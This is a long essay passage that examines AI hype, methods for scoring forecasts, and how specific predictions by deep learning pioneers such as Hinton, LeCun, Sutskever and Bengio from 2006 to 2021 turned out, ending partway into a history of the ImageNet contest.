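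People make public predictions for many reasons besides stating what they believe, and sociologists of expectations study these reasons. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, observes that new fields of technology often rely heavily on visionary claims, and that the early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results. According to Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Borup, Brown and colleagues argued in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

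Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how expectations can develop in stages. Researchers begin with a vague promise, which leads to more specific requirements and a funded project to meet them. The project leads to new promises, and the cycle repeats. The gap between promise and technology may or may not narrow each time. Expectations can also collapse suddenly and later grow again, much as they did for neural networks between the 1960s and 2012.

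Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied hopes of transplanting animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. About a decade later, many of the people Brown and Michael interviewed found the early hopes naive. A biotechnology researcher who expected stem cells to run into the same trouble blamed the search for money, saying "the pressure is to hype".

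Brown and Michael conclude that the same scientist can sound uncertain as a researcher and certain as an entrepreneur seeking investment. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which people who use knowledge they didn't produce are more confident in it than its producers, who know its weaknesses, or outsiders, who often distrust it. Entrepreneurs also risk little by exaggerating. They gain when share prices rise early, and investors, patients and governments are usually the ones harmed if the technology later fails.

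It therefore matters where a founder made a forecast and to whom. Hinton made his forecast about radiologists at a conference on the market for machine intelligence, where bold claims were welcome. But he has defended a version with a longer timeline ever since, which suggests he believed it.

Barkett applies these ideas to essays about the future that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men say they are not prophets but then make enormous predictions, and both present AGI as inevitable. Because rival companies have good reasons to sound different, Barkett attributes the similarity partly to the position they share. Two essays are weak evidence for that, and a close reading cannot show whether Altman and Amodei believed what they wrote.

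Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coins the term "deep hype" for promises so vast and distant that hardly anyone can check them, which keeps investors interested for longer than ordinary hype does. This is a fair criticism of undated claims about transforming civilisation, but it applies much less to dated forecasts such as Legg's. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability without solid empirical or theoretical support, and holds researchers partly responsible for it. Under that definition, a claim can be hype when it is made and still come true. A financial motive is a reason to ask whether the speaker believed a promise, but it does not make the promise false.

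Public statements can also be more cautious than private beliefs. Muehlhauser found that after the disappointments of the early 1970s, AI researchers learned to guard against optimistic predictions. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalls a confidential 2018 talk by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take seriously the idea that advanced AI might come soon, but feared that saying so publicly would draw others into AI without convincing them of the risks. This is one person's memory of a private event, so it deserves little weight.

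The sacrifices people make for an idea are better evidence of what they believe than what they say. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he thought several people who devoted their careers to AI were making a bad bet. Deep learning's founders also spent decades on a technique that was unfashionable. But someone may reasonably spend a lifetime on an idea they give a 20% chance of changing the world, so a career shows that a person took the idea seriously but doesn't show when they expected it to succeed.

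### How surprising is an early event?

A forecast of "in about ten years" is better treated as a spread of probabilities over many dates than as a single date, since most people who say it would not be astonished by eight years or fifteen. For example, the programmer Rémi Coulom guessed in 2014 that computers might need ten years to beat the best Go players. His guess can be read roughly as a forecast that this was as likely as not to happen within ten years. It happened after about 22 months.

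To work out how surprising this is, we need to assume how the probability is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that, as long as the event hasn't happened, its chance of happening in the next year stays the same. The probability that it still hasn't happened then halves every 120 months, so after t months it is 2^(−t/120). The probability that it happens within 22 months is 1 − 2^(−22/120), or about 12%.

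That is about the chance of tossing three heads in a row, which is unusual but hardly refutes the forecast. The same formula gives a 12.5% chance that the event has still not happened after 30 years, so a ten-year forecast is about as compatible with a wait of more than 30 years as with one of less than two.

Other assumptions give very different results, even if the forecaster still gives exactly 50% for the first ten years:

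| Assumption | Chance within 22 months |
|---|---|
| The chance per year falls, in proportion to 1/√(time elapsed) | 26% |
| The chance per year is constant | 12% |
| The 50% is spread evenly over the ten years | 9% |
| The chance per year rises in proportion to the time elapsed | 2% |

A rising yearly chance of success suits a problem that needs several advances in sequence, because early success would require all of them to come quickly. A constant chance suits a problem that one good idea might solve at any time. A falling chance suits a problem for which researchers have just acquired a new tool that will probably either work soon or not at all. A median forecast alone therefore doesn't tell us how surprised its author should be. Forecasters can fix this by giving a second point, such as the date by which they see a 10% chance of success.

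One early event can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. Suppose a rival had given even odds of the same event within three years. If the chance is constant from year to year, the rival's forecast implies a 35% probability that the event happens within 22 months, about three times the 12% implied by the ten-year forecast. Someone who found the two forecasters equally credible at first should now favour the rival by about three to one, which leaves the slower forecaster roughly a one-in-four chance of having had the better estimate.

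Confident forecasts are easier to refute. If Hinton's "completely obvious" meant he was 95% sure that deep learning would outperform radiologists on every kind of scan within five years, he gave what happened only a 5% chance. But his reported aside about ten years makes it doubtful that he meant 95%.

### Accuracy over many forecasts

A longer record gives a better picture of a forecaster than any single event. Muehlhauser points out that someone who is right half the time should be judged differently if they claimed 90% confidence than if they claimed 50%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, reflects this difference. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who always says 90% and is right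 half the time scores 0.01 on half the questions and 0.81 on the rest, for an average of 0.41.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 100% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

Forecasters can score well on easy questions, so it helps to compare them with a simple method, such as extending a past trend, which can be hard to beat. For example, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recall in *Forecasting AI Progress* that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, extended a graph of the best chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997.

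Predicting which technique will work is probably harder than predicting what machines will be able to do. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of AI timelines, argues that this is because economic incentives push people towards a useful ability more strongly than towards any one way of achieving it. By that reasoning, the founders deserve more credit for backing neural networks than they would for correctly predicting when machines would gain an ability that many groups were already pursuing.

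### Several surprises with one cause

People who think deep learning exceeded expectations can point to many early successes. If three events were independent and each had a 12% chance, the chance of all three would be about 0.2% (0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12). A forecaster who gave each event 12% would look badly wrong if all three happened. But if one cause produced all three, the chance of all three stays near 12%, because after the first event the other two are no longer surprising.

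Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that large networks work much better than expected. If they do, each of the three events has a 90% chance of happening early. If they don't, each has about a 3.3% chance. Each event still has a 12% chance overall (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.033), but the chance of all three is about 7%, roughly 40 times as high as if the events were independent.

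Progress in language models is an obvious common cause for several milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists milestones from surveys of experts, with separate entries for writing simple Python programs, answering factual questions and writing a high-school history essay, but one good language model can do all three.

In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. But if the same advances lay behind every result, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four figures. The superforecasters clearly underestimated progress, but their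 errors were probably closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

Failures can have a common cause too. Google, Ford and Tesla all missed their deadlines for driverless cars, probably in large part because rare situations on the road proved harder than their engineers expected. Counting these as three independent failures would exaggerate how far deep learning fell short. Similarly, when dozens of people change their minds after trying ChatGPT, they are all reacting to the same event.

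### What makes a statement scorable

A forecast is easy to score if it gives a date, a clearly defined event and a probability, and if people agree in advance who will judge it and on what evidence. Few old forecasts meet all these conditions. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Anyone can check this, and the level that year was about 370. But the forecast included no probability, so we can't tell how surprised the forecaster should have been.

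It is much harder to judge a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The forecast did not specify how many services would be enough, or whether a machine that was good at IQ tests and nothing else would count. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, could have come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

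Sometimes the evidence needed to score a forecast is missing. In 1980, one forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers who later tried to check this found population figures for other years, but not for 2000.

Hinton's radiology forecast had a date but no probability, no definition of "better" and no judge. To make it scorable, he could, for example, have given a 90% chance that by the end of 2021 a single AI system would make fewer serious errors than the average radiologist on 10,000 consecutive scans of all kinds. He could also have named the hospitals supplying the scans and a panel to check the answers against the patients' later diagnoses. Fewer people would have remembered that forecast, but there would be much less argument about whether he was right.

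Muehlhauser adds that we can still score a vague forecast if every reasonable interpretation of it gives the same result. Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall had no date or test, but it is wrong under any reasonable definition of a stall.

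## What the founders put on record and how it turned out

The founders seldom gave dates for their forecasts and almost never gave probabilities. But at least a dozen of their public statements from 2006 to 2021 are specific enough to check, and some include a deadline.

### Learning without labels, 2006 to 2012

In *Towards AI*, a set of slides from around 2006, LeCun listed problems that researchers should solve, including how to make machines learn useful features for themselves and how to combine learning with reasoning. He predicted that learning algorithms would become better than human engineers at designing features, and thought this had already happened in handwriting and speech recognition. It happened in photo recognition in 2012.

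The founders expected most of this learning to need no labels. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that unlabelled data is easy to get, since you can "just take a video camera and wave it at the world". He also made a numerical argument, which he repeated in 2014. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so setting them all would take about 10⁵ pieces of information a second, which the senses can supply but parents naming objects can't.

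For several years events went against this view. Around 2010 or 2011, according to a panel discussion in Paperspace's *The Future of ML*, researchers realised that they could train very deep networks directly on labelled examples. One reason was a small change in the function each unit applies to its total input. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of these functions across layers. The S-shaped function in early deep networks has a slope of at most a quarter, so over ten layers it can shrink the signal by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Its replacement turns negative totals into zero and has a slope of 1 for positive totals, which avoids this shrinkage. Bengio and colleagues call its success an "unexpected and pleasant surprise". Andrew Ng, an early advocate who co-founded the Google Brain team, had also been excited about learning from unlabelled data, but in *Unsupervised Learning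 Ascendent* he admits that these ideas "contributed only marginally" to practical performance at the time.

By spring 2015 even Sutskever had doubts. His colleague Roland Memisevic told RE•WORK, a conference organiser, that Sutskever had suggested the whole approach might be misguided. Sutskever particularly questioned the usual practice of training networks to reconstruct their own input.

In September 2014 two computer vision researchers at Berkeley, Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, made a bet about learning without labels. The leading object detector, R-CNN, had learned first from ImageNet's million labelled photographs and then from a smaller set made for detection. Efros bet a gelato that within a year somebody would match it without using ImageNet's labels. He lost. In November 2019, about four years after the deadline, Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook reported that learning first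 without labels now gave better results than learning first from ImageNet's labels on seven tasks of this kind. Neither Efros nor Malik is a founder, but their bet had a deadline and a clear test, so it shows better than any of the founders' statements how premature the hope of learning without labels was for images.

Learning from unlabelled data worked sooner for text. In 2018 OpenAI and Google each trained a network to predict missing words in a large body of unlabelled text, then adjusted it with smaller labelled sets. Sutskever co-wrote OpenAI's paper. A rough calculation shows why unlabelled text suits large networks. The 2012 image network had 60 million weights and trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each label carried at most ten bits, so the labels supplied at most about a fifth of a bit per weight. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion words and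 word fragments. Each came from a list of about 50,000 and carried at most 15.6 bits, so the text supplied at most about 27 bits per weight.

Learning first from unlabelled data also helps networks do well on new examples, which Bengio and colleagues say has proved very important. The founders were therefore right about the value of unlabelled data, but they expected machines to learn by watching the world, and the approach succeeded first with text.

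### Sutskever's guarantee

In a December 2014 talk, Sutskever claimed that a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He also claimed that a big enough network with enough data is guaranteed to succeed.

A few weeks later, Sutskever explained his reasoning in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second. Whatever the brain does in that time, it must do in about ten steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each step. A ten-layer network also takes ten steps, so with the right weights it should be able to do the same. Sutskever argued that if even one person is exceptionally good at some split-second task, that is strong evidence that a large network could be too.

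He called this a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact, because real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones. In O'Reilly's August 2015 interview *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said that the argument was old, that he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s, and that it had motivated him to work on the 2012 image network with Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students. If he remembered correctly, he believed the argument before there was much evidence for it, but he published it only afterwards.

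The argument shows at most that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Sutskever had run into this problem when he trained networks to judge whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so knowing only some of the digits doesn't help. He succeeded with strings of 29 digits but never with 31.

His forecast has held up well for perception. Networks now recognise faces, objects and speech about as well as people do, though designers soon used far more than ten layers. The best object recognisers of early 2015 already had 20 to 25. Networks also still make some mistakes that people do not. In 2013 Sutskever had helped to discover that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. The "anything" in the forecast also includes physical tasks such as catching a falling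 glass, and robots are still far behind people at those.

Course slides from the University of Toronto repeat the guarantee of success, but only for supervised learning with a large enough labelled training set. Sutskever supported the guarantee by counting possible networks. If each of N weights takes 32 bits to store, there are at most 2^(32N) different networks. By a result of Leslie Valiant's, a network trained on more than about 32N examples can't do much worse on new examples than on its training examples. For the 2012 image network, that would mean 1.9 billion photographs, 1,600 times as many as it had. In practice, networks needed far less data than the argument required.

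That argument assumes training succeeds on the examples, and nobody had a theory of why it does. In another 2015 interview, reprinted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever said there were no mathematical guarantees that it would. His word "guaranteed" therefore expressed confidence based on experience. His claim is also hard to refute, because supporters can always say that a network failed because it was too small.

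Sutskever reviewed his own record on 13 December 2024, at the conference where he had given the original talk. The organisers had honoured the translation paper he presented there, which had been cited more than 27,000 times (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). He showed his old slides and said that, on a charitable view, his claim about big networks and big data had come true. He was also pleased with the idea that a model which predicts the next word well enough captures whatever matters about the text. He thought he had been wrong about some of the engineering, including the network's recurrent design, which transformers have since replaced.

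He then qualified his earlier guarantee. Training on ever more human-written text "will unquestionably end", he said, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. On this view, the method had worked as promised but would run short of text.

### Hinton on video, pooling and reasoning, 2014

In a public Q&A on Reddit in late 2014, Hinton said he would be disappointed if in five years no system could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened", according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*. His statement includes a date and a fairly clear task, though it is closer to a hope than a forecast.

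By late 2019, systems could write a sentence or two about a short clip, often wrongly, but none could follow an ordinary video and retell it. The ability Hinton predicted arrived about four years late, in February 2024, when Google showed Gemini 1.5 answering detailed questions about the plot of a 44-minute silent film.

Hinton also called pooling, a standard operation in convolutional networks, a "big mistake" and said it was a disaster that pooling worked so well. Pooling divides a layer's output into small patches and usually keeps only the highest number in each. If a patch contains 0, 0, 7 and 0, the next layer receives the 7 but not its position in the patch. Hinton thought networks needed that information to determine how the parts of an object fit together. He wanted to replace ordinary units with "capsules", groups of units that record an object's position and angle as well as its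 presence.

Hinton and two colleagues published a working capsule network in 2017, but few people adopted it. Pooling lost ground after 2020, when researchers began to use transformers for images. Hinton was right that vision could do without pooling, but wrong about what would replace it. Transformers divide a picture into patches, give each patch a code for its position and compare all the patches with one another. Bengio and colleagues see something of the capsule idea in this, because each patch is represented by a list of numbers.

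In the same session he said he believed for the first time that deep learning would be capable of "real reasoning in the not too distant future". His evidence was a network DeepMind had just shown him, which had a separate memory and learned to sort lists. Networks that reason well at length appeared ten years later, in 2024, but they do not use that design.

### The Nature review of 2015

LeCun and colleagues ended their 2015 review by predicting that unsupervised learning would become "far more important in the longer term". Methods trained on labelled data were getting better results at the time, and even Sutskever had doubts. The prediction was right, and three years later unsupervised learning was the basis of the best language systems.

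The founders expected much of the progress in vision to come from networks that look around a picture as people do, moving a small area of sharp sight from one point to another. A convolutional network would examine one part of the image at a time, and a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, would use reinforcement learning to decide where to look next. For a decade, the best systems instead processed the whole image at once, and improved through greater depth, more data and transformers. OpenAI's o3 model, introduced in April 2025, partly revives the idea because it can zoom in on and crop a picture while reasoning about it.

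LeCun and colleagues expected deep learning to have a large impact on language "over the next few years". They thought recurrent networks would become much better at understanding documents once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. A year later, eight of the company's researchers introduced the transformer, which relies on attention and has no recurrent part. LeCun and colleagues were right about the importance of attention, but they expected it to improve recurrent networks, which models built on attention soon replaced.

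They also wrote that major progress in AI would eventually come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. They expected operations on large lists of numbers to replace rules for manipulating symbols. Today's reasoning models write their steps as words or formulas, which are symbols, but a network trained on examples chooses each step.

### Forecasts from 2016

In *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in February, LeCun (2016) asked when computers would match the brain. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and ten signals a second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. His slides listed $3,000 processors as 10,000 times slower, although the faster of the two, at 8 × 10¹² operations a second, was only about 1,250 times slower. Because real connections are complicated, he thought the true gap was probably a factor of about a million.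 Closing it would take about 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each, so he wrote "2045?" He added that computing power was not the only thing that mattered and that it might not keep growing for that long.

LeCun's caution about hardware was justified. The graphics card that Nvidia launched nine years later performs about 12 times as many standard operations a second as the one he listed, while a doubling every 18 months would have given 64 times as many. The newer card is several times faster at the lower precision that neural networks tolerate. But companies could also combine many processors. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI connected 100,000 chips in one data centre, which together can perform about 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. That is more than ten times LeCun's larger estimate for the brain, and it came about 20 years before the date he gave.

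LeCun was more confident about learning. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He thought reinforcement learning alone would need too many trials, and supervised learning too much labelling, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to make the cake. ChatGPT's makers combined the three methods in much the same way in 2022, training the model first on raw text, then on examples written by people, and finally by reinforcement.

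LeCun expected machines to gain common sense by learning to predict what happens next in video. If Gérard picks up his bag and leaves the room, for example, a machine should infer that the bag has gone too. Language models make such inferences easily, though they learned mostly from text. LeCun also predicted that most good ideas would come from universities. This looks wrong, since company laboratories introduced the transformer, the GPT models and the first successful reasoning models.

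In November, Ng gave managers a rule of thumb in the *Harvard Business Review*. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI could probably automate it then or in the near future. He explained that the most successful systems turned one input into one simple response and needed a lot of data. Sutskever had made a similar argument about tasks that take a tenth of a second, but Ng based his rule on what companies had managed to build.

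The one-second rule was useful advice for tasks such as transcribing speech or spotting spam, but it worked less well where rare cases matter. A driver takes less than a second to see that a police officer is waving cars through a red light, yet driverless cars still had trouble with such situations years later. People who read the rule as a limit on AI underestimated the technology, because by 2025 models could do many tasks that take a person hours.

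Late that year, Hinton made two forecasts in an interview with his university's news service (Robinson, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*). He said it was hard to train a network with more than about a billion weights, as many as there are connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. He expected researchers to be able to train one with a trillion in five years, which would mean doubling the number of weights about every six months.

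Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion weights in January 2021, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model with 1.75 trillion that June. Both beat Hinton's deadline, but they divided their weights among many "experts" and used only a small fraction of them for each word. By the end of 2021, the largest announced language model that used all its weights for every word was Microsoft and Nvidia's, with 530 billion. Counting only such models, Hinton's forecast of thousandfold growth was still impressive, though it was too high by about a factor of two.

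Hinton also suggested that a trillion weights might be enough to exceed the abilities of a brain with a thousand trillion, if backpropagation is a better learning method than the brain's. This was a guess, but it anticipated the argument behind his change of mind in 2023.

His other forecast was much more cautious, saying it might be "a very long time" before computers could understand poetry, jokes or satire as well as people. In April 2022, little more than five years later, Google introduced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, and published its explanations of several jokes. In one joke, Google hires an eloquent whale for its AI chip team because the whale can communicate between two pods. PaLM's explanation was that "pod" can mean a group of whales or a group of chips.

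These were selected examples, and AI did worse in a more systematic test by Jack Hessel and colleagues, which used cartoons and captions from the *New Yorker*'s weekly contest. The best models were 30 percentage points behind people at matching a caption to its cartoon. Even when GPT-4 received a written description of the cartoon, judges preferred a human explanation of the joke more than two-thirds of the time. AI did not understand jokes as well as people in 2022 or 2023, but it had come far closer than "a very long time" suggests. The headline of Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* presents AI's understanding of a joke as what changed his mind, though he still thought AI was terrible at telling jokes.

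### The 2021 Turing lecture

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton published their Turing lecture in July 2021, a year after GPT-3. It is the best record of what the three expected shortly before ChatGPT, because they wrote it together and discussed the limits of deep learning at length. Looking back on the previous decade, they found it "very surprising" that such a simple approach had proved so effective with large training sets and huge amounts of computation.

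They agreed that larger networks usually work much better and that further growth would improve existing systems a lot. But they wrote that current deep learning had "fundamental deficiencies" that scaling alone could not overcome, and they compared it with human learning to identify three:

- Supervised learning needs too many labels, and reinforcement learning needs far too many trials.
- Networks adapt poorly when conditions differ from those in training, whereas people adjust after a few examples.
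- Deep learning works best on tasks that people do quickly and without effort, and its use for deliberate reasoning was "still in its infancy".

The last point uses a distinction popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and intuitive, as in recognising a face, while system 2 works through conscious steps, as in long division. Bengio had already compared deep learning to system 1 at a conference in New York, according to *Meeting of the Minds*, and was trying to build AI capable of system 2 thought.

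The three men wanted networks that could do what symbolic AI had aimed for while still working with lists of numbers, and they did not propose adding hand-written rules. In a video quoted by The Next Web (2021), Bengio said some people thought neural networks would have to fall back on symbolic AI for certain problems, "but our work suggests otherwise". Their suggestions included units that represent whole objects, a fast-changing short-term memory, and training that reveals causes. They also thought an intuitive network might guide a search through possible plans, as in AlphaGo.

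Progress on reasoning came quickly, and mostly by other means. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave PaLM eight school maths problems with the working written out. Without any change to its weights, the model then wrote out its own working on new problems and got 57% right, compared with 18% when the examples contained only answers. Small models did not improve when prompted the same way.

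Sutskever's argument about layers helps explain this. In ten minutes of thought, a person's brain has time for about 60,000 neuron firings one after another, far more than any network has layers. But a language model runs through all its layers for each word it writes, and it can build on the words it has already written. A model with 96 layers therefore goes through 60,000 layers in about 625 words.

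In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering. On a 15-question competition for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 and explained how the model worked.

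DeepSeek's method gives the model a question with a known answer and lets it try several times. Suppose it tries 16 times and gets four right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every step of the right attempts more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. In one version, DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning. That model's score on the same competition rose from 16% to 71%, and it learned to write longer answers and check its own work.

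DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaGo's, as the Turing lecture had suggested, but gave it up because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. It succeeded with the kind of reinforcement learning that the three men had criticised for needing far too many trials. They were right about a network that has not been trained. If it picks ten word fragments at random from a list of 50,000, its chance of producing one particular answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, so it will almost never earn a reward. Reinforcement learning worked for DeepSeek because its model had already learned from text. Such a model might be right once in ten attempts, and then about four out of five batches of 16 attempts contain at least one success to reward.

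Reasoning models have since moved on to research mathematics. In 2025 Hinton said that AI keeps getting better at reasoning and had already passed the level many experts expected for that year, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter*. "Infancy" was a fair description in 2021, but that stage lasted only about three years. The founders had used the same word in 2015 for systems that combine deep learning with reinforcement learning, ten months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They did not say in either case how long infancy would last, so these were not failed forecasts, but neither passage prepared readers for the rapid progress that followed.

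The other two deficiencies have lasted longer. Language models need few labels for a new task, but they still need far more words than a child hears. The evidence on adapting to new conditions is mixed. The ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, each require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5%. OpenAI's o3 reached 76% in December 2024, although its training had included many of the public puzzles. The problem remains in the medical tools that lose accuracy at a new hospital.

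### Do reasoning models count as scaling?

Whether the Turing lecture was right about "scaling alone" depends partly on whether reasoning models are a product of scaling. Those who think so point out that the models are still transformers trained by backpropagation. OpenAI reported that o1, which has no hand-written rules of logic, became steadily more accurate as the company used more computation for reinforcement learning and as the model used more for each answer.

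Size also matters. When DeepSeek applied its reinforcement method directly to a model with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as its main model, that model scored only 47% on the competition. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that ordinary models could solve at least as many problems as their reasoning versions if they had enough attempts at each. A model that succeeds on average once in ten attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly improves the reliability of abilities the model had already gained from scale.

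But in 2021 Bengio and colleagues meant a more specific kind of scaling, and their example was the step from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Both models learned to predict the next word. A reasoning model also learns to reach correct answers, a different goal that requires problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI provided something close to a direct comparison in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, without this training. It scored 37% on the competition, while the far cheaper o3-mini, which had this training, scored 87%.

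That result favours the founders. Making models larger improved their reasoning, but a new kind of training improved it much more. The claim in the Turing lecture that scaling alone was not enough was therefore right in the narrow sense of "scaling" that the three men used, though they were too pessimistic about how much else reasoning would require. The claim would be wrong about reasoning if "scaling" meant any increase in computation, including computation for reinforcement learning. That definition is too broad, because almost every advance in deep learning has used more computation, and hardly anything would then count against the scaling hypothesis.

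### Verdicts

Each verdict in the table applies to the statement as its author worded it, and "kind" refers to the four kinds of prediction described earlier. These are well-known statements, not a random sample, so the share of correct ones is weak evidence of the founders' general accuracy. The direction of their errors is more informative. They expected too much too soon from video and unlabelled images, and too little from language and reasoning. The table omits Hinton's radiology forecast, which was assessed earlier.

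| Date | Statement | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006 | LeCun: learned features will beat hand-designed ones | Method | Happened for photographs in 2012 | Right |
| 2006–2012 | The founders: networks should learn mainly without labels | Method | Labels won at first; text revived the idea in 2018 | Right in principle, but late |
| 2014 | Efros (not a founder): a detector will match R-CNN without ImageNet labels within a year | Capability, date | Unlabelled training pulled ahead in 2019 | About four years late |
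| 2014 | Sutskever: ten layers can do whatever a person does in a fraction of a second | Capability | Largely true of perception, with deeper networks; not of physical skill | Mostly right |
| 2014 | Sutskever: a big network with big data guarantees success | Method | Worked very widely, but nobody can test a guarantee without a stated size | Right as a guide, not as a guarantee |
| 2014 | Hinton: a system should retell a YouTube video within five years | Capability, date | Gemini 1.5 followed a long film in 2024 | About four years late |
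| 2014 | Hinton: pooling is a big mistake | Method | Transformers reduced its role after 2020; capsules did not catch on | Half right |
| 2014 | Hinton: real reasoning in the not too distant future | Capability | Reasoning models appeared in 2024 | Right, but vague |
| 2015 | LeCun, Bengio and Hinton: unsupervised learning will become far more important | Method | Became the basis of language models from 2018 | Right |
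| 2015 | The same: vision will advance by learning where to look | Method | Systems that process the whole image won for a decade | Mostly wrong |
| 2015 | The same: large impact on language in a few years, from recurrent networks with attention | Method, consequence, date | Attention succeeded and recurrence did not | Right on impact and attention |
| February 2016 | LeCun: computing power may match the brain's in 2045 | Capability, date | Data centres passed his figure in 2024; single processors are far behind | Too cautious for data centres |
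| November 2016 | Ng (not a founder): AI can soon automate most one-second mental tasks | Capability | True of many routine tasks, less so where rare cases matter | Mostly right |
| Late 2016 | Hinton: a trillion weights in five years | Capability, date | Reached in January 2021, with only a fraction in use at once | Right, with a caveat |
| Late 2016 | Hinton: perhaps a very long time before computers understand jokes as well as people | Capability | PaLM explained some jokes in 2022, though people were still better | Too cautious |
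| 2021 | Bengio, LeCun and Hinton: scaling alone cannot cure certain deficiencies | Method | Reasoning improved most with a new kind of training | Right on the narrow meaning of scaling |
| 2021 | The same: deliberate reasoning is in its infancy | Capability | Reasoning models appeared in 2024 and reached research mathematics in 2026 | True at the time, but soon out of date |

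## Image recognition in 2012 and Go in 2016: how surprising they were

People who say that deep learning surprised everyone usually cite the ImageNet contest of 2012 and AlphaGo's victory over the Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. Progress on both tasks was unusually well recorded, since the contest produced a winning score every year and enthusiasts tracked the strength of Go programs from 1989. We can therefore compare each result with earlier progress as well as with what people said they expected.

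### The contest and its error rates

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began work on ImageNet in 2007 because she had found vision programs did better with larger and more varied sets of examples. Few colleagues thought millions of labelled photographs were necessary. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that labelling the pictures would take more than 18 years. They finished in about two by hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

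From 2010, Li's group ran a yearly contest using 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains the rules. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran it on new ones whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several things, so a program could make five guesses. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also showed an apple, a program could list both without penalty. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

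The table gives the winning results. The figure for 2015 comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
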